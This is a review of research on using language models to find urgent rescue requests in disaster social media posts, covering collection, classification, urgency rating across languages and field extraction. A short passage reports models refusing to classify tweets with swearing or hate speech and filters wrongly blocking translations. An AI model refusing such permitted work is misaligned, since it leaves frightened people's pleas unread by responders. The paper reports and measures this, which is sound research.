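The labelled data used to train and test models have the same gap. For TREC Incident Streams in 2021, the organisers removed highly similar tweets, then released a sample of up to 50,000 per event, or about 35,000 on average. People labelled about 2,600 per event, mainly tweets that the competing systems had ranked highly. Buntain and colleagues warn that this method, called pooling, may miss content specific to one event, because systems tend to be most confident about posts that resemble those from other disasters. A model trained on these labels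 learns from few examples of unusual wording, and missing such posts barely lowers its score in a test that uses the same labels.

Pooling is still useful for comparing systems, because the ranking of the five systems the organisers compared hardly changed when people labelled tweets further down the lists.

Exclusions also accumulate when researchers reuse old data. Nearly half of the 3,000 human-written posts in *CrisisFake* come from *CrisisMMD*, which had already left out tweets that had no images, were not in English or contained only one word.

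### Ways to recover some of the losses

The most direct remedy is a wider query. Olteanu and colleagues built CrisisLex, a general list of terms that recur across disasters, then added terms and hashtags that were common in the first three hours of the new one. Combined with the experts' keywords, different versions of this list raised recall to between 56% and 74%, while precision fell to between 61% and 42%. Used alone, the list had its largest advantage over the experts' keywords near the start of a disaster. Olteanu and colleagues called collection a "recall-oriented task" and gave up precision to improve recall. Buntain and colleagues describe CrisisLex as putting precision before recall, but that description better fits the experts' lists, which had high precision and low recall.

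A search that returns many irrelevant posts is less of a burden now than in 2014, because a language model can read them. But X charges for irrelevant posts too, so each relevant post costs about twice as much at 42% precision as at 85%. Even the version of the search with the highest recall missed about a quarter of the relevant tweets.

Searching by location avoids the problem of wording, but Xiao and colleagues cite research showing that fewer than 1% of tweets carry coordinates. Searching several platforms would help reach people like the woman in Hat Yai, who posted on Facebook, but access is an obstacle. In 2023, Northeastern University's *Researcher, disaster relief groups might have to pay Twitter for critical data* reported that no other major platform offered access comparable to Twitter's, and that Facebook had restricted access.

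People can also report directly to responders, through a web form such as Jitasa.Care or by text message. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, responders received more than 5,000 text messages an hour at the peak, according to Lewis and colleagues. If each message took ten seconds to read, 14 people would have had to read without a break to keep up, so direct reporting still needs triage. Direct reporting also depends on people having a signal and knowing where to send the message.

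Staff can use emergency-call records to check what a collection of posts has missed. Suppose the records list 400 addresses that needed rescue, and the collected posts mention only 100 of them. Staff could search the platforms for the other 300 addresses to find any posts the system missed. But the records can't replace the posts. When Xiao and colleagues removed tweets from their system but kept calls to Houston's 311 city service line, errors in estimated flood extent rose by 4.4 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model. Emergency-call records also leave out people who posted because they couldn't get through by phone, and households that did not call or post are missing from both sources.

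## How language models sort posts and which requests they miss

After collection, a model sorts the remaining posts by subject, and a wrong label can also hide an urgent request.

### From definitions to a label

Suppose the message about the insulin has arrived. A program inserts it into a prompt (the text that a language model receives), along with a list of categories and their definitions. A shortened prompt might look like this:

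> Pick the one category that fits the post best. Reply with its name only.
>
> Requests or urgent needs: people lack food, water, money, medicine or other help.
>
> Injured or dead people: the disaster has hurt or killed someone.
>
> Rescue, volunteering or donation effort: people are rescuing, helping or giving.
>
> Infrastructure and utility damage: roads, buildings, power or phones have failed.
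>
> Not humanitarian: none of these.
>
> Post: water on the stairs now, 4 of us up here with grandma and she's out of insulin. nobody picks up...

The model replies with the name of a category, and the program files the post under it. The first category is the right one here. A model could instead choose "infrastructure and utility damage", because nobody picks up the phone, or "not humanitarian", in which case probably nobody will read the post.

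*Evaluating Robustness of LLMs on Crisis-Related Microblogs* (Imran, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used a nine-category prompt much like this one. *Edge-Deployable LLMs for Classification and Value-of-Information Ranking of Disaster-Related Tweets* (Molek, Venable and colleagues, 2026) had the model write out its reasoning before the label. Both studies set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most probable next word, so a post should get the same label each time.

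The prompt above is zero-shot. A few-shot prompt adds some correctly labelled posts as examples. With retrieval, the program chooses the examples for each post by searching a store of labelled posts for similar ones. Fine-tuning, which the earlier BERT classifiers used, changes the model itself and often requires thousands of labelled posts.

### The HumAID dataset

Most tests of these methods use *HumAID*, a collection of labelled tweets. Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021) gathered 24.9 million tweets by keyword during 19 disasters between 2016 and 2019, then paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label about 77,000 of them (later papers give totals between 76,484 and 77,484). The workers had to choose one of ten categories for each tweet, even if several could apply, or mark it "can't judge".

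Two of the categories only roughly match urgent requests and casualty reports. "Requests or urgent needs" includes needs for money, so a fundraising appeal can count. "Injured or dead people" includes news, such as a headline about an earthquake in Ecuador that had killed at least 235 people. A model can classify such headlines well and still miss a neighbour's report that someone is trapped under a wall. Missing people have their own category, which contains only 358 tweets.

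How Alam and colleagues chose the tweets for HumAID also affects what the scores mean. They kept English tweets from the affected areas, then used an older classifier to remove those it judged not humanitarian, which cut 6.9 million tweets to 2.4 million. Any request the classifier wrongly removed is absent from every later test. After removing near-duplicates, the team sampled from each category separately to keep a fair spread. Urgent requests are therefore probably more common in HumAID than in a raw stream, which would make a filter's precision lower in use than in these tests.

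### What GPT-4o did with urgent requests

Imran and colleagues tested six models, all now several generations old, on HumAID's test set of 15,160 tweets, leaving out the vague category "other relevant information". GPT-4o did best, with an overall zero-shot F1 of 0.76. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model fine-tuned on HumAID, had scored 0.78.

Urgent requests were among the categories GPT-4o handled worst. It labelled 24% of them as rescue, volunteering or donation efforts, so its recall on urgent requests was at most 76%. The researchers read a sample of these errors and found that the model often mistook general calls for volunteers and donations for reports of efforts already under way. Many of the misfiled tweets may therefore have been public appeals that rescue crews did not need to see. The share of requests from stranded families that GPT-4o would have misfiled could be higher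 or lower than 24%.

The paper gives conflicting F1 scores for this category. According to its introduction, every GPT model scored below 0.60. In the results section, GPT-4o scores below 0.75 unless the prompt contains five or ten examples per category. In the appendix, GPT-4o scores 0.70 with no examples and 0.85 with ten, and only GPT-3.5 scores below 0.60. The appendix may be unreliable, because its zero-shot scores for GPT-4o average 0.86 across the nine categories, well above the overall score of 0.76. It also gives Mistral 7B an F1 of 0.70 on requests with five examples, while the main text gives 0.17.

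In *LLM-guided Semi-Supervised Approaches for Social Media Crisis Data Classification*, Ativo, Tran and colleagues (2026) later ran GPT-4o without examples on ten of the 19 disasters. It scored 0.526 on urgent requests and 0.885 on injured or dead people. This test was harder because it kept the "other relevant information" category, so the model had one more category to choose from. GPT-4o's zero-shot F1 on requests was therefore probably between 0.5 and 0.7. The gap between requests and casualty reports is more certain, since it also appears in the appendix (0.70 against 0.94).

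Adding examples to the prompt did little for most of the models that Imran and colleagues tested. GPT-4o's overall F1 fell from 0.76 with no examples to 0.74 with ten per category. According to the appendix, the same examples greatly improved its sorting of urgent requests, but the appendix has the least reliable numbers in the paper. If the improvement is real, it would matter more to a rescue team than the small drop in overall F1.

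### When a low F1 means false alarms

As the two filters in the earlier example showed, a low F1 score can come from false alarms as well as from missed reports.

Molek and colleagues tested seven models small enough to run on a laptop with an 8 GB graphics card, for responders who may have no internet connection. The prompt for sorting posts used the instructions given to HumAID's paid workers. The best model, Qwen3 8B, had an F1 of 0.894 on posts about injured or dead people but only 0.394 on urgent requests.

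Recall on urgent requests was consistently higher than precision. The clearest case is Gemma2, the smallest model, with a recall of 0.819, a precision of 0.090 and an F1 of 0.16. For every 100 urgent requests in the data, it found about 82, missed about 18 and raised about 830 false alarms.

Qwen3's recall was higher than its precision. F1 always falls between the two, so its precision was below its F1 score of 0.394. By HumAID's labels, more than 60% of the posts Qwen3 classified as urgent requests were not.

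Urgent requests make up 3.6% of the training tweets from the ten disasters that Ativo and colleagues used. At that rate, Gemma2 would label about a third of all tweets as requests. A reviewer who read only those tweets could skip the other two thirds but would miss 18% of the requests.

When a model gives each post only one label, a false alarm in one category also causes a miss in another. If a report of two people under a collapsed wall is labeled a request, the staff counting casualties may never see it.

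### Examples, retrieval and fine-tuning compared

*A Lightweight LLM Framework for Disaster Humanitarian Information Classification* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests all of these methods on HumAID with one small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the model's overall accuracy and its results on urgent requests. The zero-shot F1 and the bounds in the last row are calculated from the published figures.

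| Method | Accuracy, all categories | Precision, urgent requests | Recall, urgent requests | F1, urgent requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 42% | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| Retrieved examples | 64% | 0.23 | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Fine-tuned | 80% | at least 0.45 | at least 0.45 | 0.62 |

Giving the model retrieved examples nearly doubled its F1 on urgent requests but also made it miss more of those requests. For every 100 urgent requests, it found 61 instead of 68, while false alarms fell from about 600 to about 200. A team with few reviewers might well accept seven more misses for about 400 fewer false alarms, since it couldn't check all 600 anyway. A team with enough reviewers to check them all should prefer the version without retrieved examples, despite its lower F1.

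The choice of examples strongly affected accuracy. Accuracy fell to 33%, below the zero-shot result, when the researchers picked the examples by hand. A fixed set drawn at random from the categories raised it to 51%. People tend to pick clear, typical posts as examples, and these may be a poor guide to the messy posts that the model has to sort.

#### What fine-tuning changed

Han and colleagues fine-tuned the model with a method called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For each matrix of weights $W_0$ that it adapts, the new matrix is

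$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

where $\alpha$ is a scaling constant and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that share a small inner dimension $r$. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ together have about 262,000 at $r = 32$. The team trained about 2% as many parameters as the model contains, on one 24 GB graphics card. A version that stores the original weights at lower precision used half the memory and was almost as accurate.

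Fine-tuning raised the F1 on urgent requests to 0.62 and on injured or dead people to 0.93. An F1 of 0.62 requires both precision and recall to be at least 0.45. Precision on urgent requests therefore rose at least fourfold from the zero-shot result, but recall may have risen or fallen.

The confusion counts suggest that recall didn't rise by much. The fine-tuned model labelled 130 urgent requests in the test set as rescue, volunteering or donation efforts. If requests are as common in the whole test set as in the ten disasters above, the test set contains about 540, so the model mislabelled roughly a quarter of them this way, about the same share as GPT-4o did without any training on the task. Fine-tuning seems to have removed most of the false alarms but left this large group of misses about the same size.

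These results probably also overstate the benefit of fine-tuning. HumAID's training and test tweets come from the same 19 disasters, so the model had already seen the place names, charities and hashtags in the test. It would not have seen those for a new flood in its first hours. The zero-shot results don't have this advantage, so the real gap between the two methods is likely to be smaller. Fine-tuning a large model is also not obviously better than fine-tuning an older one. Averaged over categories, the tuned Llama's F1 was 0.78, the same as Imran and colleagues report for RoBERTa. Sánchez, Abeliuk and Poblete (2025), in *Large Language Models in Crisis Informatics for Zero and Few-Shot Classification*, similarly found that fine-tuned open models approach traditional supervised classifiers on crisis messages.

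#### Two opposite results for retrieval

Another experiment in the same paper used retrieval to give the model three similar tweets, chosen with a learned measure of similarity. This lowered accuracy by four or five percentage points for the original model and by one or two for the fine-tuned one. Han and colleagues explain that similar tweets often concern the same disaster but belong in different categories, so a tweet about collapsed houses can make the model more likely to label a tweet about casualties as "damage".

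That can't be the whole explanation, because the retrieved examples in the table also came from a search for similar tweets, and they raised accuracy by 22 points. That experiment used five or ten examples instead of three, matched tweets by shared words and laid out the prompt differently. The paper doesn't separate the effects of these changes, so it doesn't show that retrieval itself is harmful.

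A more selective version retrieved examples only when the model's confidence in its first answer was low. This improved the original model's performance but slightly reduced that of the tuned model, whose confidence averaged 0.973 even on wrong answers.

#### Using a large model to train a small one

Labelled tweets are scarce in a new disaster, so Ativo and colleagues tried a method in which people label only five tweets per category and GPT-4o labels the rest. Two small models then train on those labels while checking each other. The method's average F1 over categories was 0.61, compared with 0.42 for a small model trained on the human labels alone and 0.64 for GPT-4o on the same test tweets.

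The researchers estimate a total cost of about $36 for a disaster with roughly 4,400 unlabelled tweets, and the trained model can then run without a per-post fee. (GPT-4o itself cost about $2.76 per thousand tweets, roughly half of what X charges for reading them.) But the small models are trained on GPT-4o's labels, and its labels for urgent requests were among its worst. They will reproduce its mistakes, such as labelling pleas for water as volunteering, if those mistakes are in the training data.

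### Letting a post be a request and an offer

Some posts both ask for help and offer it. *Detecting Actionable Requests and Offers on Social Media During Crises Using LLMs* (Zguir, Ofli and Imran, 2025) gives the example of someone who is cooking for displaced families that evening and wants people to help or donate. A system that gives each post only one label has to ignore either the request or the offer.

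Their scheme lets a post be a request, an offer, both or neither. The model also lists which supplies, actions and emergency personnel the post asks for or offers, choosing from 11 options in each group. It also marks whether the post contains enough detail to act on. A request for insulin and a boat could appear under both medical supplies and search and rescue.

The researchers tested five models on 200 real tweets from Hurricane Sandy, comparing a basic prompt with one that added retrieved and random examples. They tested GPT-4o mini only with the second prompt. The table shows the range of F1 scores across models.

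| What the model had to identify | Basic prompt | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Request, offer or neither | 0.51–0.64 | 0.72–0.77 |
| Supplies | 0.41–0.76 | 0.82–0.85 |
| Actions | 0.21–0.34 | 0.50–0.61 |
| Personnel | 0.04–0.07 | 0.21–0.47 |
| Enough detail to act on | 0.43–0.60 | 0.47–0.72 |

Supplies were the easiest category, probably because people name what they need, such as water. Someone who needs rescuing may only write that the stairs are flooding, so the model has to infer that they need help. Search and rescue falls under actions, where the best model scored only 0.61. The scores combine requests with offers, so they don't show how often a model missed requests for rescue specifically.

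Examples helped much more here than in the tests by Imran and colleagues. One reason may be that the scheme is unfamiliar and has many labels, so a model learns more from seeing it applied. The examples for the real tweets also came from the same hurricane as the tweets themselves, an advantage a model wouldn't have in a new disaster.

Zguir and colleagues ran the same tests on posts that GPT-4o wrote to imitate disaster tweets. When given examples, the models scored between 0.73 and 0.77 on actions in these posts, well above their results on real ones. Generated posts are useful for trying out a scheme quickly, but they seem too easy to give a good estimate of how many real requests a filter will miss.

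### Why urgent requests are hard to sort

Casualty reports use distinctive words such as "killed" and "injured", but urgent requests share much of their vocabulary with posts from people who are helping. The HumAID categories make this worse. One includes needs for money and another includes donation efforts, so an appeal for a flood fund could go in either. The only category with "rescue" in its name is for people carrying out rescues, and no category is specifically for people asking to be rescued. GPT-4o and the fine-tuned Llama both put about a quarter of the requests in the same neighbouring category, which fits this explanation well.

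Because urgent requests are rare, their overlap with tweets about rescue, volunteering and donation efforts lowers precision more. Those tweets make up 28% of HumAID, nearly eight times the share of urgent requests in the ten disasters. If a model wrongly labels one in eight of them as requests, it will produce about as many false alarms as there are true requests, so its precision can't be much above 50% even if it finds every request. This would help explain the small models' low precision.

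Rarity alone doesn't explain the low scores. Tweets about missing people are far rarer than requests, at about 0.3% of the training tweets in the ten disasters, yet GPT-4o scored 0.70 on them and 0.53 on requests. Rarity may matter more within single events. Ativo and colleagues point out that a single category, volunteering or donations, made up more than half of the tweets from the 2018 floods in Kerala, India, where their models did relatively badly. Imran and colleagues also found that GPT models did worst on floods.

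The wording of the prompt seems to matter less. Molek and colleagues found no clear link between a category's score and its place in the list or how concise its definition was. Ativo and colleagues tried three sets of definitions with GPT-4o, from simple to detailed, and the average F1 stayed between 0.60 and 0.61. All three sets described the same categories, though, so the test doesn't show what would happen with better categories.

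#### Posts with two contents and labels that are wrong

Some recorded errors may be reasonable labels. One HumAID tweet reads "We urgently need food and water. Red Cross is coming to help." A paid worker labelled it a request. The fine-tuned Llama and GPT-4 labelled it a rescue effort, which is defensible when only one label is allowed. But the first sentence is the important one for a responder, and a system that files the tweet as a rescue effort has missed a request.

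Another tweet, from someone without water or electricity after an earthquake, is labeled "not humanitarian". GPT-4 classified it as infrastructure damage. The test counts that answer as wrong and would do the same for "urgent need", although either seems better than the official label.

In *Zero-Shot Classification of Crisis Tweets Using Instruction-Finetuned Large Language Models*, McDaniel, Scheele and Liu (2024) relabelled 225 tweets without looking at the existing labels. The tweets came from CrisisBench, which combines several older datasets. For posts about affected individuals, the dataset's labels agreed with theirs only 29% of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's agreed 76% of the time. For warnings and advice, the dataset's labels agreed 61% of the time and Claude's 48%.

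Part of the disagreement came from merging datasets with different definitions, a problem HumAID doesn't have. The researchers also chose two of the three categories because models did badly on them, and requests were not among the three. So the study shows that label errors can badly distort a model's score, but not how many of HumAID's urgent requests are mislabeled. To find that out, several people, ideally including someone who has worked as a dispatcher, would need to relabel a sample of those requests.

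Han and colleagues argue that unclear categories, rather than the model's ability, limit performance. They gave GPT-4 300 tweets that the fine-tuned model had got wrong, and it matched the official label on only 22%. Among requests that the tuned model had mistaken for rescue efforts, it matched 27%. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because tweets that one good model got wrong will include an unusually large share of bad labels and borderline cases, and any second model would do poorly on them. We can therefore infer little from the result about how GPT-4 would do on ordinary requests.

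The paper recommends merging categories that models confuse. Merging "other relevant information" with "not humanitarian" would do little harm, since few posts in either category require action. Merging requests with volunteering would also raise the score, but it would mix each request in with about eight other posts.

An agency that writes its own definitions instead of copying HumAID's could separate posts about people in danger from appeals for money, and let a post have several labels. The evidence about overlap suggests that this would help, but none of these studies compared such a scheme with HumAID's on the same tweets.

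### Refusals and answers the program can't use

Sometimes a model doesn't return a valid label. McDaniel and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models occasionally refused to classify tweets containing pornography, hate speech or foul language. In other cases, their answers didn't follow the required format. A few times, a model mistook a tweet for part of the instructions and replied that it couldn't find a tweet to classify.

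The program resubmitted a failed prompt up to three times, and the researchers excluded the tweets that still failed, about ten per model. That is too few to affect the models' scores. But frightened people swear, and a model may be more likely to mistake a post for part of the prompt if the post consists of an instruction ("send this to everyone you know"). If models refuse these kinds of posts more often than others, even a tiny overall refusal rate could matter to the people who wrote them.

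Smaller models make labelling errors of this kind more often. Zguir and colleagues tested Llama 3 on 673 generated posts. With prompts that contained no examples, it made 359 to 410 such errors, mostly labels that weren't on the list. Adding examples to the prompt sharply reduced the number of errors, though one version also produced 38 answers that the program couldn't read. Asking the model to reason step by step eliminated the unreadable answers. GPT-4o mini also produced some labels outside the list in tests by Ativo and colleagues.

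Published scores can hide these failures. Han and colleagues, like McDaniel's team, calculated their results from valid answers only. A live system still has to handle a post when the model's answer is unusable. If it skips the post, the post becomes a missed report even though no model judged it unimportant.

The safest rule is to send a post to a person if it still fails after one or two retries. At ten failures per several thousand posts, this takes a reviewer a couple of minutes. Retrying with an identical prompt at temperature zero will often produce the same failure, so the second attempt should change something, such as marking more clearly where the post begins and ends.

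Software can also force a model to choose from the listed labels, which prevents invented categories but may hide failures. A model that would have answered "unclear" must then pick a listed label, and if it picks "not humanitarian", nobody will know there was a problem. Adding "unclear, needs a person" to the list avoids this.

### What is known about newer models

None of the HumAID studies tested a frontier model released in 2026. GPT-4o consistently did better than GPT-5.1, the newest model Ativo and colleagues tried, but this doesn't show that newer models are worse at finding requests. If many of the official labels are wrong or arbitrary, a more accurate model may match them less often and score lower. The team also used GPT-4o to compare its prompts, which may have favoured that model.

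Tests in medicine suggest that small models' results are a poor guide to how large models will perform. In *PSEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sorting reports of patient-safety events, GPT-5.5 scored 94.6% on one measure of accuracy, while the small GPT-5-nano scored 71.9%. The gap may be different for disaster posts, which are shorter and leave out more information.

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) covers a task closer to judging urgency. Each chatbot assessed 112 cases, 28 at each of four levels of urgency. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 27 of the 28 most urgent cases but got only 60% of all cases right. Mistral Large recognised all 28 and got 44% right overall. Both models made most of their mistakes on less urgent cases. If the same held for disaster posts, false alarms would be a bigger problem than missed emergencies. However, 28 cases are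 few, and a written psychiatric case contains much more information than a tweet.

Testing a current model on all 15,160 of HumAID's test tweets would cost only about $42 at the price Ativo and colleagues paid for GPT-4o. But HumAID has been public since 2021, so a newer model may have seen the tweets and their labels in training, and a high score could partly reflect memorization. A better test would use a few hundred posts from a recent disaster, labelled by people whose job is to answer requests for help.

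## Urgency in different languages and spellings

HumAID contains only English tweets, so scores on it are a poor guide to how a model would handle a plea in Thai, or in Hindi typed with Latin letters. Language can also affect the next step, when the model rates how urgent a post is and so determines its place in the review queue.

### One gas leak in six languages

Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, tested this with 100 short disaster scenarios. GPT-4o mini wrote them in English, and the researchers selected a set covering six levels of urgency, from "Not Urgent" to "Critical". They translated the set into 29 other languages with a small version of NLLB-200, Meta's translation model for less widely supported languages. The smallest version of Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters, then rated all 3,000 texts. Eight graduate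 students, two native speakers each of Spanish, Greek, Bengali and Hindi, rated the scenarios on the same scale.

The table gives the model's labels for the four scenarios where they varied most across six languages.

| Scenario | English | Spanish | Indonesian | Marathi | Chinese | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major gas leak, evacuation needed | Critical | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent |
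| Tornado in city centre, rescue teams needed | Critical | Low | Medium | Critical | Medium | Not Urgent |
| Rivers rising fast, shelters needed | Medium | High | Low | Critical | High | Not Urgent |
| Strong winds, help wanted with trees | High | Critical | Low | Medium | Not Urgent | No valid label |

If the alert threshold were "High", a reviewer would see the gas leak report in English, Spanish and Indonesian but not in Marathi, Chinese or Amharic. The scenarios shown here are the worst cases, and most others varied less across languages. Language differences explain only part of the problem, because the model also misjudged urgency within a single language. In English, it rated a request for help with trees above a report of fast-rising rivers, and in Spanish it rated the tree request "Critical" and the tornado "Low".

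The model often failed to give a valid label, either refusing or answering with something that wasn't on the list. Only 14 of the 30 languages, counting English, reached 80% valid answers, so sending every failed post to a person would add a lot of reading.

Across the 14 languages, the model tended to overrate urgency. Of the scenarios it rated "Medium" in English, 51.5% moved up to "High" in translation and the rest stayed at "Medium". Overrating puts less urgent posts among the urgent ones, although it seems safer than underrating. These figures are based on averages, since the researchers averaged each scenario's labels across the translations and rounded the result. If "Not Urgent" is 0 and "Critical" is 5, the five translations of the gas leak in the table average 2.8, which rounds to "Medium", even though the model rated the Amharic version "Not Urgent". The model can therefore overrate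 urgency in general and still badly underrate urgent posts in one language.

### Bad translation or bad reading

NLLB's translation may have lost the urgency, or Llama may have misjudged an accurate translation. The difference matters because people who post in Amharic write the text themselves, so bad machine translation into Amharic would not affect their posts, but a model's bad reading of Amharic would.

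Both the translations and the model were at fault. The Marathi and Amharic versions of the wind scenario leave out the request for help, and the Chinese version of the gas leak seems to describe a leak of "atmosphere". The model rated the Marathi version of the gas leak "Low", even though that translation is accurate and says that teams are needed urgently.

The best evidence that the model misread the translations is a scenario that orders residents to leave a flood zone. The students rated it "High" in English and in all four of their own languages. The model also rated it "High" in English, but chose "Critical" in Spanish, "Medium" in Bengali, "Very Low" in Greek and "Not Urgent" in Hindi. The students had read the same machine translations, so the translations had preserved the urgency. Hindi is one of the eight languages that Llama 3.2 officially supports.

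The design still can't fully separate the two causes. A person can often work out what a clumsy sentence means when a model can't, so human agreement doesn't prove that a translation was good. There were no human ratings in Marathi or Amharic. The researchers also translated the instructions and the six labels, so a poor translation of "Very Low" could have produced a wrong answer to a correctly translated scenario. A cleaner test would use professional translations of the scenarios and keep the instructions in English. That would also be more realistic, since an agency would probably write its instructions once, in its own language.

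The human ratings also varied between languages. Most changes were between neighbouring levels, but Ticona and Anastasopoulos report some shifts from "Critical" in English to "Not Urgent" in translation. They suspect that words such as "immediately" carry different weight in different languages. Disagreement between raters may also explain the changes. Each student rated half the scenarios in English and the other half in their own language, so for any one language, different people rated the English and translated versions of a scenario.

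The study used students rather than responders, and scenarios rather than real posts. Many of the scenarios read like official notices ("evacuation and repair teams must be deployed instantly"), and the examples in the prompt were public health announcements about Covid-19. A frightened person's post about water on the stairs is probably harder to rate. But the model had only one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and a larger one would probably do better. The study is good evidence that a small model can fail badly in this way, but an agency can't use it to estimate how often a frontier model would.

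### Messages typed in Latin letters

Many people write their own language in the Latin alphabet because that is what they are used to typing. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,153 real WhatsApp messages sent to an Indian maternal-health charity in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. More than four in five of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. Models had to label each message as an emergency, not an emergency, or too vague to tell.

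Among the best models, the average F1 was between one and eight points lower for romanised messages (written in Latin letters) than for messages in the native script. In Nepali, the gap reached 24 points with some models. Different people wrote the two sets of messages, which could explain part of the gap. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o put 453 English health prompts into both scripts, and F1 was still 5.4 points lower on average for the romanised versions.

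Recall on emergencies, however, hardly differed. The table averages four of the best models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the real messages.

| What the models called a true emergency | English | Native script | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 68% | 67% | 65% |
| Too vague to tell | 16% | 12% | 19% |
| Not an emergency | 16% | 21% | 15% |

The models failed to flag about a third of emergencies in every script. When messages were romanised, they dismissed fewer emergencies outright but called more of them too vague, although the prompt told the models to choose "emergency" when in doubt.

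If staff read the vague messages as well as the flagged emergencies, they will see 85% of romanised emergencies and 79% of those in native script. If nobody reads the vague messages, these figures fall to 65% and 67%. However, staff who read them would also have to spend time reading 33% of the romanised messages that were not emergencies, compared with 17% of those in native script.

Khullar and colleagues also looked at why models got romanised messages wrong, using GPT-5.1 to examine the written reasoning of a smaller model, Qwen3-32B. In 73% of the errors on real Hindi messages, the model had interpreted the message correctly but chosen the wrong label. In Kannada, it had misinterpreted the message in 81% of errors. Clearer triage rules might help with the Hindi errors, but they would do little for Kannada messages that the model misinterprets.

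### Typos, and English from other countries

Imran and colleagues list typos among the vulnerabilities of the models they tested, but the effect was not statistically significant for GPT-4o or Mistral. Each typo in a tweet lowered GPT-4o's odds of a correct label by about 6% (p = 0.077), and the effect for Mistral was smaller. Tweet length had a clearer effect, with 100 extra characters lowering GPT-4o's odds of a correct label by roughly 15%.

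Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, added artificial typos to texts in 12 languages and tested 18 open models. The typos followed each language's keyboard layout, so a wrong letter was usually next to the right one. With one typo for every ten words, the performance of Qwen models barely changed on a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, but their accuracy on a reading test fell from just over 50% to about 45%. Sorting posts is closer to the sentence task, so typos may affect it less, but recognising an indirect plea for rescue takes more inference.

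Typos generally harmed model performance less in widely used languages than in less common ones. They did more damage to translation into English, which English-speaking responders need, than to translation out of it.

Imran and colleagues also found that all six of their models did worse on tweets from countries where English is not the main language. These tweets were in English, so the finding doesn't show how well the models handle posts in Sinhala or Spanish. The disasters differed too, which may explain some of the gap. GPT-4o scored 0.76 on tweets from these countries, about the same as its overall score, so its gap was probably small.

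### Comparing the remedies

#### Translating first

An agency could translate every post into English before a model rates it. Translation models are better at translating into English than out of it. In tests by Ticona and Anastasopoulos, NLLB averaged 41 into English and 32 out of it on a 100-point measure of similarity to human translations. The scores for individual languages are less trustworthy. NLLB is listed as scoring 5.6 into Latin American Spanish and 45 into Nigerian Fulfulde, which suggests that some rows of the results table are in the wrong order.

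Commercial systems now cover more languages. *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (Bansal, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tested Google, Microsoft and several language models on pandemic-related text in 36 languages. Google usually scored highest, but support for Dinka, Kanuri and Nigerian Fulfulde was still poor. OpenAI's content filters also wrongly blocked some of the GPT models' translations. The test text came largely from Wikipedia and medical papers, and the scores measure closeness to a reference translation, so a translation that loses the word "now" could still score well.

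Khullar and colleagues found that translating romanised messages into English raised GPT-4o's F1 on triage from 75.9 to 78.9, and converting them to native script raised it to 80.1. But F1 covers all three labels, and GPT-4o's recall on emergencies fell sharply when it had to convert and reason through every message before labelling it.

| GPT-4o on romanised messages | F1 | Recall on emergencies |
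|---|---|---|
| Label the message as written | 75.9 | 64.3% |
| Convert every message first | 77.7 | 51.7% |
| Convert only those first called too vague | 82.5 | 69.3% |

An agency that compared only F1 would choose to convert every message rather than none, and would then miss about 13 more of every 100 emergencies. Converting only the vague messages works better because emergencies that the model has already flagged stay flagged, and the second pass can only add to them. Only 24% of messages need that second pass. However, this method can't recover an emergency that the model first labelled routine. A system could instead rate both the original and the translation and keep the more urgent label. That would miss fewer requests than either rating alone but raise more false alarms. Neither research team tested this approach.

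#### Models tuned for a language

A model built for local languages won't necessarily outperform a general one. Sarvam-M, which its developers optimised for Indian languages, scored roughly 10 to 15 points below the best general models in tests by Khullar and colleagues, and it lost nearly seven points when messages were in Latin letters. Sarvam-M is fairly small, so these results don't show that tuning is useless. But a model sold for a language may not be able to read it the way people type it.

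#### Reviewers who speak the language

A change of script seems to have very little effect on how people label messages. In a test by Khullar and colleagues, annotators working independently on 200 messages agreed on 88% of those in native script and 87% of those in Latin letters. For languages such as Tigrinya and Sorani Kurdish, Ticona and Anastasopoulos recommend relying on human translators for critical messages.

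It is difficult to find enough native speakers. The 14 people needed to keep up with Haiti's text messages in 2010 would have had to read Haitian Creole. Native speakers also can't correct a rating on a post that never reaches them. If few posts arrive in a language, an agency could skip the model's rating and have a speaker read every post. Reading 1,000 posts at ten seconds each takes just under three hours.

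#### Testing each language before use

A single recall figure can hide a large difference between language groups. Suppose 160 of 200 urgent posts are in the main local language and 40 are in a minority language, and the system finds 90% of the posts in the main language and 50% of those in the minority language. Overall recall is 82%, even though the system misses half of the urgent posts in the minority language. None of these studies measured recall on real rescue requests separately by language, so the size of such gaps in practice is unknown.

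Agencies can check before a disaster whether the software misses urgent posts in local languages. Native speakers could write 50 urgent posts in each language, using the scripts and spellings people use, and mix them with ordinary posts. With only 50 urgent posts, a measured recall of 80% could be off by about 11 percentage points either way, but a fall from 90% to 50% would be clear. Agencies need to repeat the test whenever the software changes. Bansal and colleagues found that Microsoft's translations from English got worse in almost every language between 2023 and 2025, then mostly recovered in 2026, while those into Somali and Tagalog declined.

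## Places, casualty figures and summaries: details lost after a post is found

Even when a post is sorted correctly and ranked high in the queue, its details may not reach a crew. Responders may see a short record or a summary instead of the post, and the program that writes it can lose the address, miscount the people or leave out the request.

### Turning a post into fields

For extraction, a prompt lists the fields that responders need, and the model fills them in from the post. A good record of the invented post about insulin would look like this:

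| Field | Value | Wording in the post |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Green house behind the temple, Canal Road | "green house behind the temple on canal rd" |
| People | 4 or 5, one elderly | "4 of us up here with grandma" |
| Condition | Out of insulin, water rising indoors | "she's out of insulin", "water on the stairs" |
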